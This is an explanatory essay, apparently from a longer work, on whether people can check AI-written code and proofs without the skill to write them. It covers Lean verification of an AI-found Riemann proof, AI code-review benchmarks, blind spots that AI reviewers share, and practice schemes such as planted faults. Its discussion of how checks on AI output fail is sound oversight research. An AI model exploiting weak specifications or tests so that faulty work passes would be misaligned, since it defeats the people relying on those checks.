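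More capable AI will guess people's intentions better and ask more questions when a request is unclear, so programmers will have fewer of its choices to correct. The comparison with compilers will hold best where people can say exactly what they want and a machine can check that the code does it. For other software, someone still has to find out what the AI decided, which at present often means reading the code.

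## When can work be checked without the skill to produce it?

To find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, someone could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83 × 97. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in one step, even if they could never have found it. If all work were like this, the last premise of the review paradox, that nothing can replace the skilled reviewer, would be false.

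Checking that 8,053 has *no* factors is much harder. With school arithmetic it takes 24 divisions, and stopping after 20 would not prove it. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a fault can often demonstrate it, but approving a piece of work means claiming that it has no serious faults, which is harder to show.

### What checking requires

| What decides whether the work is good | Example | What people still have to do |
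|---|---|---|
| A mechanical test | Does the program crash on this file? | Choose the test |
| An outcome that soon shows itself | Do the new delivery routes save time? | Notice a failure and find its cause |
| An agreed standard | Does the submission follow the rules? | Settle borderline cases |
| Judgement with no quick answer | Will this design still suit us in five years? | Judge |

Mechanical tests work very well for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. A tool called Address Sanitizer detects these errors as the program runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But Address Sanitizer only detects errors that somebody triggers. Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error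 in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated testing had missed for 16 years. The error occurs only if a single video frame has 65,536 separate slices, and frames in ordinary videos have a handful.

Such a tool misses many faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. A shop's website may run smoothly even though it pays the same refund twice.

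People who lack the skill to produce a piece of work can sometimes judge it by its results. A delivery firm can see within weeks whether an AI's routes save time, even if nobody there could have planned them. This is a poor way to check a bridge or a payment system, where the first visible failure may be a disaster.

A reviewer can compare work with written requirements when there is an agreed standard. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), an AI and several human experts judged whether programs broke explicit rules. The AI agreed with the experts' majority verdict 85% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. A firm could use such an AI to check routine rules, though it would still disagree with the experts on about one program in seven.

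Design, strategy and rare diagnoses are the hardest to check, because it may take years to find out what the right answer was. Even a single comment on someone's code can be difficult to judge. Experienced engineers who labelled such comments for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found the work complex and slow, and an AI judge could not meet a strict standard of agreement with all three annotators.

### How computers checked the Riemann proof

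Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it on 20 November 2026. This conjecture from 1859 concerns a function whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The proof was 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it.

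Computers could check the proof because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language for writing proofs as small steps that a program called a kernel can verify. If a step uses an earlier theorem of the form "if A, then B", the proof must also include a proof of A. The kernel accepts B only after checking that this proves exactly A, and that check doesn't require understanding why the argument works.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks:

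1. Experts had confirmed that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several kernels, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

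Computers did nearly all of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the kernels checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Understanding the proof takes longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft explanation, which still rests on 13 numbered hypotheses that it does not prove.

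The first check needed people who know number theory. Their task was easier because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit this proof. But Alpöge's release also proved results about related functions, using its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that a person has to read. In two of the statements, a "less than" sign excludes genuine zeros that lie elsewhere, and changing it to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

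Lean can accept a false statement as meaningful, but this mistake is fairly safe because Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI that had to translate into Lean a faulty argument that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The AI made *x* a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer.

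Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, as with about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

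### Choosing what to prove about software

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) hoped that formal proof would replace human review of AI-written code. It doesn't matter if an AI invents bad proofs, because the checker will reject them.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that 239 test programs built from these libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. An ordinary test covers only the inputs somebody tries. A proof like this would rule out the kind of error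 that went unnoticed in FFmpeg for 16 years, as long as the real computer behaves like the simplified one in the proof.

Anthropic took the properties from existing tests, so Claude did not have to decide from scratch what counted as a failure. Those tests check mainly for crashes, so a library that opened every photograph upside down without crashing could pass them all, and the proof would still be valid.

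Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that specifications need experts. But their examples are persuasive. One is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, they must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived and what happens if the computer runs out of memory. A proof that assumes unlimited memory doesn't show that a real queue will behave correctly when memory runs out.

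A program's formal description can also fail to match the program. When researchers asked Claude to write one for Etcd, a widely used database, it largely reproduced a description from the academic paper behind Etcd's design. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on grammar but only about 46% on matching the code. Translating the program by fixed rules avoids much of this problem, and the proofs for the 123 libraries were about the compiled programs themselves.

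### Tests that faulty code passes

Most software teams rely on tests, which run a program on chosen examples and compare the results with the right answers. A person who can't write the program can still see whether it passes, but a pass means little if the tests are weak.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined bug fixes written by 39 AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. A stronger set of tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of the 14,446 fixes that had passed the benchmark's own tests, even though people had screened those original tests for fairness.

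Yet the stronger tests may demand too much, because they are based on the official repairs, which sometimes do more than the bug report asked. Shen and colleagues examined 55 faulty fixes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. An AI judged that the bug report clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in most of the rest. To decide whether a test is too weak or too strict, someone has to know what the program's users need.

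### How many faults AI reviewers find

In the benchmark used in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, AI agents reviewed 1,000 past changes to public software that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. A model released five months earlier identified 47.7%. Newer models have come out since.

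The researchers chose the cases so that human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. It would therefore have been very useful as a second reviewer, but firms that relied on it alone would have missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had been catching.

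Combining the two gives 82.1%, the human half plus 64.2% of the other half. This assumes that people would review just as carefully if they knew an AI was also checking, but the flight simulator experiments on complacency suggest they might not. The benchmark also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet, so the true share could be lower.

The agents scored up to 25.5% lower on one large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public software. Finding the rest required knowledge of other parts of the program or of the project. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the agents were better at finding severe bugs. If people lose skill by leaving coding to AI, one serious loss may be their knowledge of how a particular system fits together.

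Shen and colleagues also measured false alarms. They had three Claude models review 90 fixes to Django, 55 faulty and 35 sound. The reviewers could read the whole program and run their own tests. At the highest effort setting in the study, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the faulty fixes and rejected two of the sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.7. At the lowest, it accepted 37 faulty fixes and again rejected two sound ones, for a d′ of about 1.1. Like people, AI reviewers miss more when they check less, but a firm can make them check more by spending about eight cents more per review.

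Even at the high setting, the reviewer missed 45% of faulty fixes. If one in six fixes is faulty, as in the benchmark's Django results, this reviewer would cut the escape rate from 16.7% to about 7.6%. That is a large improvement, and the true figure may be better, since some of the "faulty" fixes may have done all that the bug report asked. But firms that let such a reviewer approve changes alone would still accept many faulty ones.

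### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second AI helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10% of the pieces of code an AI writes are faulty and an AI reviewer misses 20% of the faulty ones, so 2% of all pieces are faulty but pass review. Now suppose half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and 20% of the rest. The proportion of all pieces that are faulty but pass review triples to 6%. A test that included only faults unrelated to the shared misunderstanding would not detect this increase, because the reviewer would still miss 20% of them.

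Shen and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers share blind spots. Their three models each reviewed two further faulty fixes at three effort levels, and all 18 reviews accepted the faulty fix. If the reviews had been independent, all nine reviews of a given fix would have missed the fault less than 1% of the time. Two fixes are a very small sample, but they show that a unanimous verdict can be weak evidence when the reviewers are similar.

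Asking the same reviewer again may not help either. Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the fixes a second time and gave the same verdict each time, so its misses look more like gaps in knowledge than lapses of attention. With only 20 repeats, though, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

Some of Opus's errors may come from its training. It often seemed to remember the official repair for a bug. In reviews where this memory appeared to influence the verdict, it accepted 71% of faulty fixes, compared with 46% in the others. Perhaps it accepted fixes that looked like the one it remembered and overlooked the differences. But it may also have relied on memory in the harder cases, which could explain the higher rate.

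None of this shows that a model is especially lenient towards its own code, because the fixes came from many different agents. Human authors and reviewers can share assumptions too, particularly if they trained together. Still, a firm that uses the same model to write and review its code probably gets less protection than the reviewer's average score suggests. It would do better to add a reviewer with different weaknesses, and a person is currently the most different one available.

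### Who judges the reviewing AI?

If an AI reviews the code, someone has to judge that AI. Using a second AI to do this doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to judge the second AI too. Bainbridge raised the same concern about alarms that monitor machines.

People can measure a reviewer's record without understanding how the reviewer works. Anyone can test a thermometer in melting ice, even if they couldn't build one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses this approach. Three AI models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each review had found the known bug. The researchers labelled 40 reviews themselves and agreed almost perfectly with the vote, which gave them some confidence in the vote on thousands of others.

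Testing reviewers against known answers ends the regress only if those answers are right, and producing them takes skill. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels on all 90 of their fixes and changed 11. The test cases must also resemble real work. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), AI reviewers scored 0.847 on artificial bugs but only 0.066 on real pull requests, on a scale where 1 means finding every fault with no false alarms. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because studies of real pull requests often count a valid comment as wrong if no human reviewer made it. Even so, a firm that tested its AI reviewer only on artificial bugs could badly overestimate how well it reviews real code.

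Old bugs make poor test questions for another reason. Given only the bug report, Opus 5.5 could reproduce about two thirds of the official repairs' lines that were not in the report. A firm therefore needs a supply of fresh cases, and it would need thousands of them to test for severe faults that occur once in a thousand pieces of work. Someone has to recognise the faults in those cases, so measuring AI reviewers reduces the need for skilled people but does not remove it.

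Lean's developers have dealt with the regress more thoroughly. In August 2026 they found bugs in the official kernel that could in principle have let it accept a false proof. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. Although the official kernel itself checked that proof, a false result would now have to get past several programs with different code. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's creation, hopes that a bug in one checker will not be in another (2026, *Riemann con leche*). This approach works because the rules of logic are few and exact, so different teams can write separate programs that should always agree, whereas nobody has equally exact rules for good software design.

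### What escapes the paradox, and what skill remains

The review paradox applies least when people can say in advance exactly what they want and a machine can check all of it. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, since no human had ever been able to produce one. The people who certified it had to recognise a correct statement of the problem, but they did not need to be able to solve it. Properties such as "never crashes" are similar. People can also judge work without the skill to produce it when its failures appear quickly and do little harm.

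People without the skill to write ordinary business software can only partly check it. Tests, proofs and AI reviewers can remove many of its faults, but other faults depend on intentions that nobody wrote down. A skilled person is still hard to replace in design, strategy and rare diagnoses, because reviewers have no reliable answer to compare the work with when the decision has to be made.

When machines check the work, people still need the skill to write specifications and choose tests. For the refund button, a useful specification might require that a customer never gets back more than they paid, even if the connection to the bank fails and the website tries again. Someone who can't program could write that requirement, but to think of the failed connection they would need some knowledge of how payment systems go wrong, which people have usually gained by building or running them.

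AI can help here too, but so far its specifications are unreliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty software specifications that AI had written. People can test a specification by trying it on examples whose answers they know. A shop manager can see as easily as an engineer that a specification is wrong if it accepts a case where the customer gets two refunds.

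Much of the work of specifying software may need less technical skill than it seems to, provided that someone raises the right questions. A shopkeeper can decide whether refunds should expire after 30 days. An AI that asked about such choices in plain language would let people settle many of them without reading code, but someone would still have to notice the questions it failed to ask. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers' failures involved never testing a specific requirement, so even people who can write code often don't think of the right test. It is unclear whether people can learn to think of the right tests without years of building software.

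## What keeps reviewers competent when machines do most of the work?

If firms still need people who can think of the right test, they have to keep those people in practice. The fourth premise of the review paradox is that reviewing alone won't do this. If the premise is true, a firm can't expect engineers who only review to stay good at it, and has to pay for some other kind of practice. It should then check whether that practice helps people find more faults, or only helps them work better without the machine.

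### Can reviewing be its own practice?

Writing teachers have tested something close to this. Lundstrom and Baker (2009), in *To give is better than to receive*, studied 91 students in nine English-language classes over a semester. The "givers" wrote comments on sample essays by students they didn't know, while the "receivers" revised the same essays using comments already in the margins. The givers' own writing improved more than the receivers' did.

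The gain depended on how much the students already knew. *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students?*, a University of British Columbia blog post about the study, reports that beginners who gave comments improved more than those who received them, especially in organising and developing an essay. Intermediate students showed no significant difference overall, but the researchers did find an advantage for those who gave comments and were taking their first English course in the United States. The researchers assumed these students were new to peer review, but the blogger objects that students in other countries review each other's work too.

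In 2011, Kwangsu Cho and Charles MacArthur randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to review other students' papers, to read the same papers without commenting, or to do neither. All of them then wrote a paper on a different topic, and the reviewers wrote better papers than the readers. Judging work and explaining what is wrong with it therefore seems to improve students' own writing more than reading alone does.

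These experiments count against the strictest version of the fourth premise, because reviewing work made people better at producing it. But the students had plenty of room to improve, and Lundstrom and Baker's beginners gained the most. An engineer with ten years' experience may have little left to learn from reviewing an ordinary change to a program. Neither experiment measured how many faults people found or followed people who had stopped writing.

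Reviewers also need to find out what they missed. Someone who catches 80% of faults sees only the kinds they already recognise. When they miss one of the other 20%, usually nothing happens, just as when they approve sound work. More of this practice could make them faster and more confident without helping them catch more faults. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop trustworthy intuition only where situations follow regular patterns and they get clear, prompt feedback on their judgements. Volz's students kept practising with the slide rule but never learned which answers were wrong, and they got worse.

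Feedback can also do harm when faults are rare, because people who get it after every picture become more reluctant to report a rare target, as described earlier. Caruso and colleagues found no such effect when people got a summary after a block of pictures, but all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. They also describe experiments in which researchers exaggerated how many targets people had missed. This made people more willing to report a target, and too willing to do so in a simulated mammography task.

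A firm could send each reviewer a monthly list of the faults they let through. Reviewers would learn more from this than from being told after each approval that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Rules that make people practise

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, and added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Aviation regulators have adopted versions of both ideas.

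Under US rules, airline pilots may fly passengers only if they have made "at least three takeoffs and landings in the type airplane" in the past 90 days, though they may do these in an approved simulator. Pilots who fall behind must requalify under supervision, which includes a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Outside the airlines, pilots who fly by instruments generally need to have logged "six instrument approaches" and practised holding patterns and following a course in the past six months. The instrument rule covers more of the thinking skills that Casner's pilots had lost, but it doesn't require pilots to switch off the autopilot.

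The minimum number of landings required of pilots, which works out at one a month, is probably too low to keep them proficient. The European minimum is similar. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had made more than three times as many landings, and about a quarter of them still strayed too far from the approach path.

Simulator checks cost more and cover more. Standard US rules require airline captains to pass a proficiency check every year, with another check or a training session in between. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators for "manually controlled loss of reliable airspeed", which began the Air France 447 accident. A simulator lets people practise a rare failure without waiting for one. However, such training didn't help Casner's pilots with unfamiliar faults, so it may not carry over to failures that nobody thought to include.

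In 2013 the FAA warned airlines that continuous use of automation "does not reinforce a pilot's knowledge and skills in manual flight operations". The FAA encourages hand flying, and it issued fuller guidance in 2022. Hand flying on ordinary trips costs little money, but it takes attention the pilot would otherwise spend on monitoring, so it is best done when the crew isn't busy.

The evidence for all these rules concerns how well pilots fly without automation. Studies linking recent practice to steadier hand flying support the general idea behind the rules, but they don't show that practice makes pilots better at noticing when the automation is wrong.

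Breast screening is closer to review because it requires practice at judging. The UK's screening programme expects each reader to interpret mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year, while the US minimum is 960 examinations over two years. If about eight women in a thousand have cancer, a reader at the UK minimum will see around 40 cancers a year and one at the US minimum about four. A large caseload is therefore partly a way to make sure that readers keep seeing cancers.

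Large caseloads may not help people find more problems. In a US study published in 2011, Diana Buist and colleagues found that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but detected a similar share of cancers. Radiologists choose their jobs, so even the difference in false alarms may reflect who takes high-volume jobs rather than the effect of practice.

British readers also take a test called PERFORMS, usually two sets of 60 difficult cases a year, and then compare their answers with the known diagnoses. They learn of their misses within days, whereas a cancer missed in ordinary screening could take years to surface. But because readers know they are being tested, a good score shows that they have the skill without showing that they use it when screening on a busy afternoon.

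AI will make caseload rules harder to keep. If it cut the number of readings by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, a reader who now does 5,000 a year would do 2,800. The programme would then have to lower its minimum, employ fewer readers, or have people read more scans than it needs them to.

### Handing the task back

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a remedy for complacency in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while an automatic system monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, the researchers switched off the system for one group for ten minutes, so those participants had to monitor the engines themselves. Participants in another group got the task back only if they had been monitoring badly.

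For the first 40 minutes, everyone detected few of the system's failures. Two groups then did ten minutes of manual work, after which both detected significantly more failures than people whose system had stayed on throughout.

This is direct evidence that returning a task to people can improve error detection, and the manual work took only ten of the 90 minutes. It probably reminded people to look at the engines, or reminded them what a fault looked like. It can't have restored a lost skill, because nobody loses one in 40 minutes. An engineer who fixes one bug by hand between reviews might likewise become more attentive, but that wouldn't show that an hour of coding a week prevents years of skill loss.

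### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors who see an AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it and never form their own. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing". In their online experiment, 199 people decided how to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it.

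Together, these methods made people less likely to accept wrong advice than showing them the AI's answer with an explanation did. People still accepted some wrong advice, and the methods helped those who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a firm that lets its staff choose their own tools may end up without those designs.

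A later test with professionals shows another drawback. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. Recording findings first didn't take them longer, which suggests that they had been forming a view anyway. It may have changed their threshold for overruling the AI without making them better at telling when to do so. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did about equally well with AI as a first or a second opinion, which doesn't suggest a large benefit from judging first either.

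None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether judging first preserves skill. It plausibly would, because each case gives the person a little practice at the original task.

With code, though, the AI's answer is the whole program, and writing a rival version first would cancel most of the time saved. It would be quicker for reviewers to write down, before opening a change, what it has to do and two or three ways it might fail. If an AI has also reviewed the change, they could read the code before the AI's comments. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most of the programmers who left a defect in place had never tested a specific requirement. A list like this would at least make reviewers name one, though it might not be the right one.

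### Planting known faults

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was planted. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting targets also helps people find the real ones. In four experiments, students searched for a letter among similar letters. Real targets were rare, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In all four, planting raised the detection of real targets, and false alarms stayed very low.

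The gain was specific to what the researchers planted. In the fourth experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In the second experiment, the researchers never planted one of the two letters for some students, and those students got no better at finding it.

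Eye tracking helps to explain this. When the researchers planted targets, people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't inspect more of the display. So if a firm plants only crashes caused by missing settings, its engineers might learn to look for missing settings and could still miss a bug that lets a customer claim a refund twice.

Even without feedback on the planted targets, people improved at finding the letter planted most often, apparently because they had come to expect it. With feedback, they also improved slightly at finding the other letter. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, since people can't learn from a planted target they never noticed.

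Becker and colleagues also cite research from real airports, in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the planted images aren't always convincing. Screeners who rated a sample saw flaws in about a quarter of them.

Planting enough faults to change reviewers' expectations would take a lot of work. In the first experiment, 25 of the 250 ordinary displays had a target, and the researchers added 50 displays with planted targets, so a quarter of all displays contained one. If 2% of a firm's code changes are faulty, it would have to plant about 31 faulty changes for every 100 real ones to reach the same share.

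A smaller number of planted faults can still show how well reviewers perform as a group, but not individually. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over enough cases and drawing those cases from a large library that represents the real threats.

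Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents, and giving overseers a break, different work or retraining if they miss too many. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may start aiming for good scores rather than careful review. Consent also matters. In 2021 Linux's maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent them deliberately faulty changes without telling them.

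Another option is to add a second person. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer rare targets than people working alone. In a different experiment, people missed fewer when each searched for one type of target than when everyone searched for every type. Becker and colleagues note that studies of pairs have had conflicting results, and paying two people for every review is expensive. Dividing the types of fault between reviewers may be better value. One engineer could check a change for security and another for whether it does what the customer asked.

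### What engineers and endoscopists are doing now

Some of Anthropic's engineers have adopted their own version of the pilots' rule. One told Anthropic that they occasionally do a task by hand even when they know Claude could do it, because "it helps me keep myself sharp". That may well be right, but nobody measured the effect. Voluntary practice is easy to drop in a busy week, and the people who volunteer may not be the ones who need it most.

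Endoscopists have gone further towards a common standard. In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). The society recommends that doctors have basic competence in endoscopy before they use AI, understand how AI works, train with approved systems, know about biases such as automation bias, and not rely on AI alone. Its sixth recommendation is that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

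The society's six recommendations are expert opinions, because it found no prospective studies to base them on. At least 90% of those who voted agreed with each one, which shows consensus among specialists but not that the advice works. Mori and colleagues acknowledge there is no established way to remove the biases they describe. None of the recommendations calls for experienced doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI, although, according to the text, a period without it might be needed to see how it has affected their skills.

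Monitoring can reveal a problem only if there are enough cases. A doctor whose true adenoma detection rate is 28% could easily record anywhere between 19% and 37% over 100 colonoscopies by chance. A fall like the one in Poland, from 28% to 22%, would be hard to distinguish from chance in one doctor's figures, so a hospital would need to pool results from several doctors. It also has to count colonoscopies done without AI separately, or the AI may hide the decline.

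In June 2026, Yuichi Mori, who led the work on the curriculum, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The Norwegian trial, which came out the same month, can't show whether a break from AI would restore lost skill, because Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away from doctors who turned out not to have lost any.

### A programme for a team that only reviews

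Suppose a team of eight engineers now reviews AI-written code and writes almost none. The programme below combines the remedies that seem most useful. The time estimates are rough and assume that a review takes 20 minutes.

| What the team does | Cost in working time | Evidence | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each engineer reviews ten changes with planted faults a quarter, then sees the answers | 27 hours a quarter, plus preparation | Planting helps people find rare targets in pictures | That it works for code, and at this rate |
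| Reviewers list what could go wrong before they open a change, and read AI comments last | A few minutes per change | Judging first makes people less likely to accept wrong advice | That a list is enough |
| Each engineer gets a monthly list of the faults they let through | A few hours a month | People need feedback to learn | That enough faults come to light |
| Each engineer codes without AI for half a day a week, and a colleague marks the work | 32 hours a week, plus marking | Practice slows the loss of unaided skill | That it improves review, and that half a day is the right amount |
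| Everyone takes a test twice a year, rested, warned and unhurried | 64 hours a year | It helps to separate lost skill from lost attention | That the test resembles real work |

The planted faults should come first, because without them the team can't tell whether anything else is working. With eighty a quarter, the team has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share caught between one quarter and the next. The faults should be varied and drawn from ones that have escaped before, since people mostly get better at finding what they have seen. The engineers should know about the scheme and agree to it, managers should see only the team's results, and the system must block the release of any planted fault. The twice-yearly test should also include changes with no faults.

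The half-day of coding takes by far the most time of any part, adding up to most of one engineer's week across the team. Its link to better review is also the least certain. To get the most from it, engineers should choose tasks that require tracing how the system works and debugging it. They should work on the program they review, so that they also keep up their knowledge of how its parts fit together.

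New engineers need a different plan, since they have no old skill to maintain. They should write and debug a lot of code themselves before they approve anyone else's, perhaps with an AI tutor that gives hints but not solutions. The evidence from the Turkish pupils and the programmers learning Trio supports making learners work through problems, but it doesn't show how many months of such practice a reviewer needs.

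A large firm could test whether the coding half-day is worth the time by randomly splitting 40 teams into two equal groups. For a year, one group would code unaided every week while the other spent that time on extra reviews, and everyone would take the same test before and after. If the teams that coded wrote better code by hand but found no more faults than the others, the firm could drop the half-day for experienced reviewers and put the time into planted faults and feedback. If they found more faults, the firm would have much better evidence than anyone has now that reviewers need to keep writing code.

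## Who pays for skills that are rarely used?

Even if unaided coding helps reviewers find more faults, a firm may decide it costs too much. Firms rarely had to make that decision before, because engineers who wrote code all day learned to judge code along the way, at no extra cost to the firm.

Economists use the term "learning by doing" for skill gained as a by-product of production, and Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on it in 1962. One of his examples was aircraft factories, where the labour needed to build an airframe fell by about a fifth each time the total number built doubled. Arrow also argued that other firms benefit from what one firm learns, so firms left to themselves invest too little in learning.

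When AI produces the work, employees no longer get practice as a by-product of doing it. A firm that still wants the skill has to pay for practice separately and compare the cost with what the practice saves.

### When practice stops paying

Suppose a firm reviews 10,000 items a year and loses $5,000 on each faulty one that passes review. Practice for its reviewers costs $200,000 a year and raises the share of faulty items they catch from 50% to 80%.

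| Share of items faulty | Practice? | Errors that escape | Cost of escaped errors | Total cost with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | 250 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 5% | Yes | 100 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.5% | No | 25 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| 0.5% | Yes | 10 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

When 5% of items are faulty, practice prevents $750,000 of losses, far more than it costs. If a better AI cuts the faulty share to 0.5%, practice prevents only $75,000 of losses, and the firm saves money by dropping it. Practice breaks even when about 1.3% of items are faulty.

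Dropping practice is efficient here if the firm bears all the costs. Only 25 errors get past review, compared with 100 when the reviewers were practised and the AI was worse. A firm whose reviewers are out of practice may have foreseen the loss of skill and accepted it, as in Gan and Gan's model.

The firm has to predict its future fault rate correctly. Suppose unfamiliar work occasionally pushes the rate back up to 5% for a year, and reviewers can't regain their skill in time. Keeping them in practice wastes $125,000 in a normal year and saves $550,000 in a bad one, so it pays if bad years come more often than about once every five and a half years. If reviewers can relearn within a few weeks, which may often be true of experienced people, the firm could wait for a bad year before having them practise.

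### Costs the firm can ignore

Some of the harm from an escaped error may fall on people outside the firm. Suppose each escaped error also costs customers $15,000 that they can't recover. At a fault rate of 0.5%, practice would then save the firm and its customers a combined $300,000 a year, more than it costs. The firm would still save only $75,000, so it would drop the practice.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose that once in a hundred years, on average, the AI produces a fault that would cause $100 million of damage if it escaped. Raising the chance of catching it from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth $300,000 a year. But a firm worth $20 million can't lose more than $20 million, so to its owners the same improvement is worth only $60,000 a year. Even adding the $75,000 saved on ordinary errors doesn't cover the cost of practice. A manager who drops the practice has about a 95% chance of getting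 through ten years without a disaster, and may conclude that it was pointless.

Workers can also take their skills to another employer. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms won't pay for general training if rivals can hire the people they train. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* how professional firms solved this. A law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so the associate's work paid for the training while it was under way. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training up front, and a rival may hire the associate before the firm gets its money back.

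Trainees could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. But few new graduates could afford to work for nothing, let alone pay an employer to take them on.

### Four models of how expertise gets passed on

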